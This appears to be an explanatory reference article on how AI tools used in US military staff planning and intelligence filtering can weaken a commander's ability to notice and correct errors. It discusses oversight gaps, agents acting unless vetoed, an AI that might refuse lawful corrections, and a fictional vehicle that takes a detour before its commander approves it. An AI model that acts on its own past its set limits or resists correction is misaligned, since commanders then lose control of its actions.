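# Human override authority when AI does military staff planning

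## What a military staff does and what a commander must be able to correct

A commander is the officer who holds legal authority over a military force and answers for what it does. One person cannot read every report, time every convoy and write every order for thousands of soldiers, so armies give senior commanders a staff of officers who gather information, prepare plans and write orders but have no command authority of their own. In US headquarters, AI systems now do some of this work, sorting intelligence, drafting plans and comparing options. The commander can still override them by rejecting, changing or stopping what they have proposed or begun. How effective that power is depends on which steps of the headquarters' routine use the software, and on what the people around it can still see and change.

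### Who does what in a headquarters

Every US Army unit of battalion size (several hundred soldiers) or larger has at least four numbered staff sections. The United States Institute of Peace's *Guide for Participants in Peace, Stability, and Relief Operations* lists them. Section 1 handles personnel, section 2 processes intelligence for the commander, section 3 handles plans, operations and training, and section 4 handles logistics, from ammunition to rations. A letter before the number shows the level, with S for a battalion or brigade, G for a headquarters under a general, and J for a joint force from several services. Larger headquarters have a separate section 5 for future planning, so section 3 can focus on running the current operation.

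The numbering of staff sections follows the commander's own duties. The Army's *Staff Officers Field Manual* (1940) grouped the duties of all commanders under four heads (personnel, military intelligence, operations and training, supply and evacuation) and based the staff on them. Those heads survive as sections 1 to 4. Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* goes further back and argues that Napoleon would recognize a modern staff. Each section does part of the commander's thinking, so a commander who accepts the intelligence section's picture of the enemy has already accepted many judgments about which reports to trust.

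### From a mission to an order

The U.S. Army turns a mission into orders through the seven-step military decision-making process (MDMP). The Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) describes it as a repeatable method for understanding a situation, developing a course of action (one candidate plan for carrying out the mission) and producing a plan or order.

A brigade of a few thousand soldiers might receive a mission from its division 72 hours before it must move. In the first step, receipt of mission, the staff collects the division's order, maps and its own latest figures, and decides how long planning may take. Under the U.S. Army's rule, subordinate units get at least two-thirds of the available time, so the brigade has at most 24 hours to issue its own order. In the second step, mission analysis, the staff works out what the division requires, which facts and assumptions matter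 and what limits apply. The commander gives guidance, including the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state that is meant to guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits the situation.

Third, the staff develops courses of action. It weighs the two sides' combat power, generates options, places units on the map for each, and prepares a sketch and a written statement. The fourth step is analysis, in which officers play each course of action against the enemy's likely responses in a wargame, a structured simulation where players make decisions and see the consequences. They compare the courses of action in the fifth step, often in a matrix of scores, and the commander approves one in the sixth. In the seventh, the staff writes the order, sends it out and hands the plan to the officers who will run it. According to *The Operations Process* (2022),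 a chapter of the Army's operations manual, the commander and staff keep assessing the operation afterward and revise the plan through fragmentary orders, which are short orders that change the original one.

In one of the guide's examples of staff reasoning, an officer notes that the brigade has 200,000 gallons of fuel on hand and deduces that it can maneuver for only another 24 hours. The officer recommends asking higher headquarters for 400,000 gallons more and drawing a limit of advance on the map in case the fuel does not arrive. A busy commander may look only at the line on the map. If the first figure was wrong, the line is wrong too, and the commander cannot tell by looking at it.

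By the sixth step, the commander is choosing among options the staff generated, based on facts the staff gathered. The commander may reject all of them but cannot choose an option that nobody drew up. After a rejection in the 23rd hour, the brigade must either issue a hasty order or use some of its subordinates' 48 hours. Units short of time also often omit steps, according to the foreword of the Army handbook *Military Decisionmaking Process*.

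### Where AI now does staff work

Accounts of AI planning often mention four American systems. Palantir's Maven Smart System merges intelligence feeds on a single map, flags possible targets and ranks the forces that could strike them, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Thunderforge, a program of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, brings AI agents (systems that pursue a goal over several steps using software tools) to planning and simulation at the US Pacific and European commands, according to Breaking Defense reporting relayed in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). COA-GPT is an experimental Army tool that generates and compares courses of action. Its developers describe it in the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen,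 accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's department-wide portal to commercial chatbots, where Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini in August 2026, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

Maven and COA-GPT are at very different stages. Every combatant command, the top tier of US operational headquarters, was using Maven by March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026). A Pentagon official said it had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). Its uses have spread to logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026). COA-GPT, by contrast, was being tested in July 2026 at an Army experiment at Fort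 Irwin, California. Its developers hope it will cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but they report no measurements of this.

The best-known performance figure for Thunderforge also needs care, because it comes from a vendor and the test behind it has not been published. Newsroom America repeats the claim that planning teams finished mission analysis 36 percent faster, with output at least as good as that of control groups, and identifies the testers only as "a leading defense research organization". Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement for an e-book about such agents, applies the same figure to strategic and operational planning as a whole, although mission analysis is only one of seven steps.

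Three captains, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, give a fuller account of their brigade's exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point. When they received the mission, they fed the division's order to an AI tool that pulled out tasks, constraints and deadlines. Within an hour they had sent their battalions a warning order, an early notice that lets subordinates start preparing. A second tool drafted the mission analysis. The plans officer later talked through the scheme for twenty minutes, and a tool turned the transcript into a draft brigade order within another thirty minutes. The brigade's executive officer used AI to generate awkward questions about the plan, such as what would happen to the artillery schedule if the main attack broke through half an hour early. The staff produced three complete orders, each in about 23 hours.

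The captains kept AI away from course-of-action development, the commander's intent, the acceptance of risk and the signing of orders. Even so, its drafts contained wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines (the lines on a map that pace an advance), control measures that were not in the original order, and travel times off by thirty to sixty minutes. Section chiefs caught these errors because they refused to assume the output had been checked. The list can include only errors that someone caught, and the captains give no count of those that were missed.

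| Step of the MDMP | AI work | Where | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Receipt of mission | Extracts tasks, constraints and deadlines | Fort Polk exercise | Modern War Institute |
| 2. Mission analysis | Drafts the analysis; sorts and flags intelligence | Fort Polk exercise; Maven | Modern War Institute; CSIS |
| 3. Course-of-action development | Generates candidate plans | COA-GPT, in experiments | Army Research Laboratory |
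| 4. Course-of-action analysis | Builds simulation scenarios | Thunderforge | Newsroom America |
| 5. Course-of-action comparison | Compares candidate plans | COA-GPT, in experiments | Army Research Laboratory |
| 6. Course-of-action approval | None: the commander decides | | |
| 7. Orders production | Turns a spoken plan into a formatted order | Fort Polk exercise | Modern War Institute |

The software sits on both sides of the one step where the commander formally decides.

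### The right to say no, and a "no" that works

Formal authority is the right to say no. Commanders keep it when they use Maven, Thunderforge or COA-GPT, because these are decision-support systems, which give people information or recommendations and leave the formal decision to them. Effective authority is the ability to say no in an informed and timely way and be obeyed. A commander can lose effective authority while keeping formal authority, even if no rule changes. For example, a commander may be allowed to erase the limit of advance but have no way to learn that the fuel figure used to set it was a day old. That commander has formal authority over the line but very little effective authority.

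A human *in the loop* of an automated system approves each action before it happens, while a human *on the loop* watches and can intervene. An officer who does nothing therefore blocks the action when in the loop but allows it when on the loop. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), a former senior official drew a similar distinction about Maven, contrasting its use to come up with targets for human review with running command and control off the platform, which the official called "a big deal."

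Both phrases fit a single strike better than a plan. A plan contains hundreds of smaller choices about which report to show, which assumption to adopt and which option to drop. The commander approves the whole plan in step six and is at best on the loop for most of those choices. So there can be a human in the loop for the order but not for the evidence behind it.

The phrase "in the loop" is even less precise when planning never finishes. The Defense One essay reports a comparison of designs for a staff with AI agents across three scenarios of a Chinese campaign against Taiwan. In the preferred design, agents revise plans continuously and offer the commander a set of options. The essay describes this design as keeping humans in the loop and reports that it beat the alternatives, but it gives no scores and doesn't specify which revisions a human would have to approve.

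### Four conditions for a correction

It helps to break effective authority into parts. Correctable authority is a command arrangement in which the commander can notice an error, has time to respond, is willing to overrule the AI, and thereby changes what happens. Each condition matters only if the ones before it hold, so together they form a chain of conditional probabilities. Suppose a plan contains a serious error. Then:

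P(corrected) = P(notices) × P(has time, given notices) × P(overrules, given notices and has time) × P(takes effect, given all three)

The chain is this reference's own device, and the numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. If each of the four links holds nine times in ten, the whole chain holds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.6561, or about 0.66. A headquarters that does well at every stage would therefore still carry out about one serious error in three. To correct nine errors in ten, it would need about 0.974 at each link. If three links stay at 0.9 and the fourth falls to 0.5, the product drops to about 0.36. Even if the other three links were perfect, the product would be only 0.5, because the chain can't be more reliable than its weakest link.

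Multiplying these probabilities works even when the links depend on one another, because each probability is conditional on the earlier links. The second number, for example, is the chance of having time among the cases where someone noticed the error, which may be low if people tend to notice late. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply a detection rate from unhurried analysts in one experiment by a rate of overruling from another as though both described the same headquarters. The chain also covers only real errors, so it leaves out the damage a commander does by overruling sound advice.

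A case without AI illustrates the links. Pitts (2025), in *Planning*, recalls the rehearsal for a night attack by an airborne infantry battalion training at Hohenfels in Germany. The plan sent four companies down the same route to the objective. At the end, when the commander asked for final questions, one company commander asked in what order they were to march. Nobody had decided. The senior officers looked at each other, quickly devised a scheme and left. A subordinate who would have to carry out the plan had noticed the gap, and there was just enough time to fix it because the rehearsal came before the attack. The officers were willing to change the plan because no one was defending the gap.

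### What changes when the staff work is done by AI

Human staffs have always shaped their commanders' choices, and often badly. The U.S. Army's *Staff Facilitation of Commander Decision Making in LSCO* (large-scale combat operations) reports that observers of several large Army command exercises found that staffs often failed to supply the information commanders needed to decide. *Building a Unit Planning Standard Operating Procedure (PSOP)* (Scott, 2024) observes that in an inexperienced battalion staff, one main planner tends to write the plan around the movement of troops and leave the rest poorly coordinated. A commander with a staff like that has formal authority but a weak chain, even without AI. An AI-assisted headquarters should be compared with staffs like these, and AI may well do better on some links. The Fort Polk captains argue that they spent the hours saved on clerical work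 understanding the problem and visualizing the fight, which should help a commander notice a bad plan.

AI errors can be harder to spot than a human planner's, though. A tired captain's mistakes often come in rough work that prompts a second look, but the most dangerous failure the captains saw was what they called "hidden confidence", text that is polished, correctly formatted and wrong. A commander can also ask a human planner, whose career and reputation depend on the answer, where a number came from. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) wants the Pentagon to organize AI agents as subordinates under human commanders, but concedes that an agent, unlike a person, does not become answerable by being put in a position, so the commander must own all of the risk.

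Scale is the other difference, perhaps the larger one. A human planner's blind spot spoils the plans of one battalion, but a model's blind spot can turn up in every headquarters that relies on it, and a neighboring staff is then less likely to catch it. This is an inference from how the systems are built, and no one has documented such a failure in the field, but the reliance on a single supplier is real. Anthropic's Claude was the language model behind Maven, and CSIS quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, as saying that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor."

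Michael promised never to depend on a single model again. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September 2026 the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic. Using more vendors would reduce the risk of a shared blind spot, but after a switch, what the section chiefs learned about the old model's errors may not apply to the new one. When an intelligence officer leaves, the commander meets the replacement and watches the first few briefings closely, but a new model can look the same on screen as the old one.

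## What doctrine and law allow a commander to delegate

A commander who delegates a task remains responsible for how it turns out. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), the manual on how Army commanders direct their forces, states, "While commanders can delegate authority, they cannot delegate responsibility." The Army wrote this rule with human subordinates in mind, and officers and scholars now disagree about whether it also fits an AI agent that drafts a plan. Governments have written most of their rules on human control for weapons, so those rules largely don't cover planning software.

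### Authority moves down, responsibility stays

Under the doctrine of mission command, a commander states the intent and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. The Army's reason is that no single person knows enough, or can decide fast enough, to make every important choice in a battle. A captain at a blocked road usually understands it better than a general who sees it only on a map. Commanders can therefore delegate decisions to subordinate commanders and to their own staff, and may limit that authority to a subject, an area or a period of time. They must identify the decisions they will keep, and they write the commander's intent themselves.

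The manual's model case is a pair of letters from April 1864. Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's resources, but let him decide how. Grant asked to see the plan as early as possible. Sherman sent it within days, adding that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general. The reply showed that Sherman understood why Grant wanted the attack, and it gave Grant a chance to object before the army marched.

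Commanders remain responsible for the tasks they delegate. Otherwise, they could get rid of a risk by assigning it to someone else, and would have little reason to choose subordinates carefully or check their work. The U.S. Army requires both, and also expects commanders to give subordinates the information, forces and time the task needs. Subordinates still answer to their commander for how they used the authority, so when a human subordinate decides badly, both the subordinate and the commander have to explain themselves, whereas only the commander does if the subordinate is a program.

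The Army also distinguishes the art of command from the science of control. Control deals with what a staff can measure, such as movement rates, fuel consumption and the effects of weapons. Command needs judgment and, in the manual's words, "depends on actions only human beings can perform." Planning involves both. *ADP 5-0 The Operations Process* (2019) has the commander, with staff support, concentrate on conceptual planning, that is, understanding the problem, setting the end state and sequencing the operation in broad terms. The previous edition (2012) had the commander "drive" the process while the staff assisted.

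Real plans are hard to divide into science for the software and art for the commander. In the earlier example of the brigade with 200,000 gallons of fuel, converting gallons into 24 hours of movement is science. Drawing a limit of advance is a judgment about risk, because the brigade could instead gamble on resupply. A tool that generates a whole course of action does the arithmetic and makes that judgment in one pass, and the map doesn't show the commander which parts were calculated and which were judgments.

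The Army's Mission Command Center of Excellence prepared the mission command manual. The Army closed the center on June 30, 2026, and moved its people and duties to the Combined Arms Command, according to the U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Command inactivates Mission Command Center of Excellence* (2026).

### Acting unless told to stop

The US Navy delegates in a way that looks even better suited to fast software. Under *command by negation*, subordinates report what they intend to do and go ahead unless a superior stops them. In a carrier strike group, one officer runs air and missile defense, another hunts submarines and a third deals with surface ships. Each acts in that field without asking first, because an incoming missile leaves no time to ask. The senior commander follows the reports and can veto any action. In Navy messages, the abbreviation UNODIR ("unless otherwise directed") means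 that the sender will carry out the announced plan and take silence as consent.

In the U.S. Army, soldiers wherever possible report what they intend to do, then do it unless the commander specifically denies permission. If they cannot reach the commander, or an opportunity is about to pass, they must depart from their orders, provided they stay within the commander's intent.

Command by negation puts the senior officer on the loop, but it works only if the subordinate's report arrives early enough for the officer to veto the action. The officer must also read the report and know enough to recognize a bad idea, and the subordinate must obey a veto. Finally, there must be few enough reports to read. An admiral can follow a handful, but planning agents that revise continuously could produce hundreds, and a log would not distinguish the reports the officer approved from those the officer never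 read.

An experienced captain also judges which moves the admiral would want to hear about. With software, someone has to write that judgment down beforehand as a reporting threshold.

Such an arrangement carries risks even during planning. A draft plan has no force until the commander approves it, but a headquarters sends instructions to its units long before then. The brigade at Fort Polk sent its battalions a warning order within an hour of receiving the mission. If an agent issued that order unless somebody objected, the battalions would already be loading trucks when the commander first looked at the problem. The commander could still veto the order, but doing so would be more disruptive.

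### Rules written for weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. Its core requirement is that designers build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The Directive does not define "appropriate" or set a minimum amount of time or information for that judgment. Because the requirement applies to design, a weapon that allows human judgment can satisfy it even if the operator exercises none.

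The Directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in Devitt, 2023, *Meaningful Human Command*). Neither COA-GPT nor a language model that summarizes intelligence reports engages targets. Both fall outside the Directive, which expressly excludes systems that are not weapons.

Maven is a harder case because it does some targeting. The Directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to identify targets, cue them to an operator and prioritize them, as long as the operator selects which to engage. It applies if engineers build those functions into a missile launcher. But if the functions run on a headquarters map and an officer radios the choice to a gun crew, the natural reading is that only the gun is a weapon system. The crew still judges whether to fire, but no one has to show that a human judged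 which ten targets, out of thousands of reports, reached the list.

The definitions were still in dispute in July 2026. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, called for an update, arguing that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Some Pentagon rules apply more broadly. For example, a 2024 manual on operational testing, quoted in *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), defines AI broadly enough to include systems that make recommendations. But the manual governs how the Pentagon tests such systems and does not specify which decisions a human must make.

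Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) places the duty to verify targets on "those who plan or decide upon an attack." The United States never ratified the treaty, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. A staff officer who passes on a target list drawn up by software is still planning the attack, so the duty stays with that officer and with the commander who approves the attack. The law is much less settled on what counts as feasible checking when software has already sifted the reports.

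The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than fifty states have endorsed, is the international statement that best fits staff work. It covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. It also names automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, by following wrong advice or missing what it failed to flag. The Declaration calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits, so that they can judge its output in context and reduce the risk of automation bias. It is not binding, and training is the only remedy it offers for this bias, though even a trained officer may have only a few minutes to read a plan.

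A United Nations group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons is trying to draft the elements of an agreement under a mandate that runs to 2026. It works by consensus, so a single state can hold up a text. The talks long centred on "meaningful human control", but by 2025 the group had moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", as Hepworth and colleagues report. The newer phrase gives states more room to decide what a situation requires. The talks concern weapons that select and engage targets, not planning tools.

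The broadest commitment, and the least documented, came after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, which, taken literally, would cover planning. No written statement released after the talks contained this commitment, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). China described keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), but that phrase doesn't single out any particular decision. When Presidents Biden and Xi agreed two years earlier that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included the agreement in their written accounts, but staff officers have no comparable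 text about planning.

### Can an AI agent be a subordinate?

Nichols thinks it is a mistake to call AI agents tools, because officers already give them a goal and leave them to work through many steps alone, which is delegation. Armies have long experience of delegating safely by stating an intent, setting limits, and certifying people before sending them out. Calling an agent a tool ignores that experience. Nichols has tested delegating to agents only on a small scale, commanding dozens of them as a hobby since 2023, and admits to failing at first to convey intent to them.

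The proposal is most useful on how a commander would learn what an agent can do. Nichols points to results from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, yet failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A general impression of competence would mislead a commander about such an agent, so Nichols wants agents certified task by task, on real missions. Units would also control the models they use, which would ease the problem of a new model replacing the old one while the interface stays the same.

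Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) argue in *AI Command and Staff* that this leaves out what makes delegation work between people. Mission command rests on mutual trust and shared understanding. Subordinates take the initiative because they trust the commander to stand behind them after an honest mistake. A good staff officer "owns" a problem because soldiers will live with the result and because the officer must personally brief the plan. Staff work also helps a headquarters understand its own plan. If AI agents do that work, the plan may be sound, but there may be nobody who knows it well enough to change it when the enemy does something unexpected. They conclude that AI can help with the science of control but "cannot assume the art of command."

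Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that commanders develop command judgment by exercising it. Officers who habitually follow a machine would then have less of that judgment when they needed to overrule one.

Wilcox and Metcalf draw on Army War College games from July 2025, which they call anecdotal, and argue that generative AI cannot, by design, reason its way to anything unprecedented. That second claim is weak, and the games used GPT-4o, which is far behind the models of December 2026. Their argument about understanding does not depend on that claim, though, because a flawless AI planner working alone would leave the staff just as ignorant of the plan. *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* offers a better reply, arguing that software can condense the mass of battlefield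 information while preserving frontline commanders' autonomy. Both could be right, since condensing reports for a commander differs from doing the staff's thinking, but it is hard to notice when a tool has moved from the first to the second.

Hepworth and colleagues accept that machines cannot take part in mutual trust but still propose commanding them. They describe meaningful human control as an operator supervising a system and stepping in when needed. In war, they argue, an enemy will jam the link that supervision depends on, and waiting for a human sacrifices the speed that made the system useful. Armies do not supervise human subordinates this way either. Under *meaningful human command*, the commander would give an intent and limits to a system that engineers had already tested and certified, and the military chain of command would remain accountable for the result. *Humanity's Last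 Order* (Lacey, 2026) suggests that war could become too fast for human thought. If it does, the intent may be most of what a commander contributes.

Devitt's "advance control directive" works like the advance care directives that patients sign to settle their treatment before they lose the ability to choose. A commander would work through a system's likely decisions in simulation, with fast events slowed down and slow ones sped up, and then sign the directive before the system acts. Hepworth and colleagues propose a less contractual arrangement that leaves more to the machine, which would work out from the commander's intent what to do in cases nobody had listed.

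In one fictional example, an unmanned ground vehicle is carrying an unconscious soldier to surgery. The commander has chosen a partly concealed route and instructed the vehicle to send a recommendation if leaving that route would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour adds 7 percent. The vehicle sends a message, which doesn't get through, and takes the detour. The commander's approval arrives partway through the detour, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

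A human driver would have done the same, and Army doctrine would have supported the driver. But the commander approved the detour only after it was under way, so the decision to take it depended on how the vehicle interpreted the commander's intent. The vehicle's justification for going ahead was a dead radio link. That justification is much weaker inside a headquarters, where the planning agent and the commander may be in the same building and the agent can usually ask someone before it exceeds its limits.

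Hepworth and colleagues also revise Robert Bunker's earlier assessment of which principles of mission command a machine can meet. Bunker wrote that assessment for the Association of the United States Army.

| Principle | Bunker (2020) | Hepworth and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, if it means confidence in how the system performs |
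| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

Four of the six answers improve, partly because of recent advances in AI and partly because the principles succeed in the story of the vehicle. A story can illustrate how a machine would meet a principle, but it is not evidence that a real machine does. On shared understanding, Hepworth and colleagues concede that researchers have measured only the human's understanding of the machine and have not even defined the machine's side.

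### Where the comparison with a human subordinate breaks down

A planner who knowingly passes on false figures may face a court-martial, and that prospect makes planners more careful. Engineers can retrain or withdraw a faulty model, which may fix the fault, but the threat of this does not deter the model from making errors. Nichols deals with this by placing the whole burden on the commander. This is clear in law and gives commanders a strong reason to check, but it is less convincing as a way to assign blame. Devitt notes that people are not morally responsible for outcomes they could not have foreseen. A commander who approves a polished plan with an error no reasonable check would have found is still answerable for the result, but is hardly at fault, and nobody else may be at fault either.

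Shared training is a better test of Nichols's dispute with Wilcox and Metcalf, because here doctrine partly favors Nichols. The U.S. Army does not require people to know each other before they work together. In large-scale combat, where units are regrouped often, commanders must assume a basic level of trust in new teams, based on common doctrine and education. A captain from another division has taken similar courses, and a commander can safely infer that a captain who can plan a river crossing can also read a map. The METR results show that this kind of inference fails for an AI model, because success at a 30-hour task did not guarantee success at a ten-second one. Certification can replace some of what shared training provides, but it has to test many more tasks, including ones too basic to test a captain on, and testers have to repeat it when the model changes.

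Subordinates also protect a force from its own commander. They question orders that do not fit what they see, delay reckless ones and refuse those that are manifestly unlawful. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) warns that an army which replaces them with perfectly obedient systems loses this check, so a corrupted order from the top could pass down the chain of command without resistance. Staff officers provide the check first, while a plan is still a draft. An officer asked to plan an attack on a hospital can refuse, which causes delay and creates a witness, but an AI agent that drafts whatever it is told to provides neither safeguard.

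Designers could build a system to refuse unlawful orders, but one independent enough to do so might also reject a lawful correction that it misread as unlawful. Commanders also have reasons to resist such a feature. Torges observes that they readily adopt safeguards that protect their control but tend to oppose those that constrain them. A partial solution is to let an agent refuse to draft a plan, and report why, but never refuse an order to stop. The distinction between starting and stopping is less clear for human soldiers, because stopping can itself be a crime when it abandons people they have a duty to protect. An order to stop rarely poses that danger for software that only writes plans, at least until units begin to carry them out.

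## How AI selects the intelligence a commander sees

Before a staff can draft a plan, someone has to choose which intelligence the commander sees. A large headquarters takes in drone video, satellite images, radar tracks, intercepted messages and written reports from its units, far more than its staff can review. If software makes the selection and leaves out an important report, the commander may have no way to correct the resulting error, even with the authority to reject every plan.

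### From sensor to short list

Software first *fuses* the incoming data: it works out that a radar track, a photograph and a radio intercept all concern the same truck, and joins them into one entry on a map. It then labels the entries and ranks them, for example by threat or urgency. A language model may condense the documents attached to an entry into a paragraph. An officer then reads the top of the list, and the commander sees what that officer passes on. Errors can enter at any stage. Fusion can wrongly combine two trucks into one entry, and a summary can omit the most important sentence in a document.

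Most of the public evidence about such systems in American headquarters concerns Palantir's Maven Smart System. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes it as combining computer vision, machine learning and data integration. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarize documents for Maven, which ranks ways to strike a target, down to the fuel and munitions required. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps identify points of interest but does not create targets directly. Senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven in the war with Iran to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

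Before 2026, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match, with twenty people, a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000, according to Kahn and colleagues. Some of those 2,000 people presumably read raw reports and might have remembered one that a ranking would have put near the bottom. None of these accounts explains the most important details of the filter: how Maven orders its entries, how long a list an officer sees, and what happens to the entries below the cutoff.

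Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, separates systems that gather and display battlefield data, such as the Army's TITAN ground stations, from systems that also suggest courses of action, and places Project Maven in the second group. On this view, displaying data improves a commander's awareness, while suggesting actions changes the decision itself. In practice the two are hard to separate, because a display that shows 200 reports out of 10,000 largely determines which enemy units the staff will plan against, even though it suggests no action.

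### The filter a commander writes

Armies filtered intelligence for commanders long before they had this software. Under US doctrine, a commander sets a short list of *commander's critical information requirements*, questions the commander needs answered to make a particular decision. Some concern the enemy and the terrain, and others the commander's own forces. A brigade commander might ask whether the enemy's reserve tank battalion will cross the river before dawn, and whether any of the brigade's own battalions has less than twelve hours of fuel. The staff can propose questions, but the commander decides which ones go on the list. The staff then sends reconnaissance to find the answers and reports them as soon as they arrive.

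Commanders know what is on this list and why, and can change it when the situation changes. The list also keeps unanswered questions visible. If nobody has reported on the tank battalion by midnight, the staff can see the gap and send a drone to look. A ranked feed doesn't show such gaps, because it fills the screen with 200 entries whether or not the most important report is among them.

The commander's list of critical requirements covers only what the commander thought to ask. The Army's 2003 command manual used the term *exceptional information* for a report that would have answered a critical requirement if anyone had foreseen the need for it. The manual relied on officers to recognize such reports and pass them up without being asked. Software that searches for anomalies might identify them better than tired officers on a night shift, or it might rank them last because nothing like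 them had mattered before.

A headquarters could have software rank reports by how well they answer the commander's questions. The commander would then control the criteria, but the software would still judge which reports meet them. For example, a villager's report of heavy engines near the river at night may answer a question about tanks without mentioning tanks.

### Five missing reports

In a hypothetical example, a headquarters receives 10,000 reports in a day, and 50 of them matter to the commander's decision. The software shows 200 reports, including 45 of those 50. This is a good filter because it removes 98 percent of the reading and keeps 90 percent of what matters. More than one in five of the reports shown is important, compared with one in 200 of all the reports received.

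An officer who carefully reads all 200 reports may notice that the software mislabeled a truck as a missile launcher, and can then strike it off the list. But reading those 200 will not reveal the five reports that the software left out. A commander can reject a wrong recommendation, but the chance of noticing a missing report is close to zero. Since noticing the error is one of the four conditions for a correction, the commander's time and willingness to overrule the software hardly matter here.

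The natural response is to check the discarded reports. There are 9,800 of them, and five matter, which is one in 1,960. If an officer reads a random fraction *f* of the pile, the chance of missing all five is about (1 − *f*)⁵. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, that figure has to fall to 0.05:

(1 − *f*)⁵ = 0.05, so *f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

The officer would have to read about 45 percent of the discarded reports, or some 4,400. At a minute each, that would take 73 hours, and the brigade in the earlier example had 24 hours to issue its order. Even then, the officer would find only about two of the five on average. To have a 95 percent chance of finding all five, the officer would have to read about 99 percent of the discarded reports, which would make the filter pointless. If a busy staff had time to check only 200 discarded reports, it would have about a 10 percent chance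 of finding any of the five.

Random checks are more useful for judging the filter than for correcting any one day's plan. If officers check 200 reports a day, they would find about three missed reports in a month, which might be enough to suggest what kind of report the software tends to drop. Officers can also search where misses are more likely, such as just below the cutoff. This can catch reports the software ranked slightly too low, but not those it ranked far too low, which sit near the bottom of the pile with thousands of others.

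### The triage trap

Eli Talbert, an Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports US Special Operations Command, named this problem the "triage trap" in January 2026. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) argues that AI-enabled workflows determine which options reach a commander before the commander weighs any of them. Doctrine governs who may decide and how authority passes down, but it assumes that commanders can see their options. Talbert distinguishes this problem from automation bias. As Talbert describes that bias, a commander looks at several plausible targets and picks the wrong one because the machine favored it. In the triage trap, the commander sees a single "best" target and can only approve it. Training people to be skeptical may cure the bias, but it can't show them targets that the system left out.

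Automation bias already covers much of the triage trap, because it includes missing what a machine failed to flag. Kahn and colleagues call this an error of omission.

AI filtering of reports does seem to differ from a failed warning light in how easily a person can find the missing information. A pilot who trusts a warning light that stays off can still check the fuel gauge, and skepticism gives the pilot a reason to do so. An officer whose system has discarded 9,800 reports may be very skeptical and still not know where to look. This difference is enough to justify separate remedies, whether or not the problem deserves a separate name.

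Some of Talbert's examples fit the argument better than others. In 2003, crews of Patriot air-defense missiles trusted automated classifications over human observations that contradicted them, which contributed to the shooting down of two friendly aircraft. But as Talbert acknowledges, the crews could see the contrary evidence. Talbert also cites reports that Israeli officers spent little time reviewing targets proposed by an AI system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think that the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels human commanders had accepted.

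Talbert describes a training exercise in which Talbert's team played the enemy and used AI to watch a hotel's surveillance cameras. When an opposing player left through a side exit with head lowered and in a simple disguise, the software ranked that camera's feed below others with more confident matches. Later, another sensor suggested that the player had left the building, and an analyst rewound the footage by hand and recognized the player's uneven walk. This is a single anecdote, and Talbert doesn't offer it as proof, but it shows what recovering from such an error requires: a separate sensor that contradicts the picture on the screen, footage that still exists, and an analyst with time to review it.

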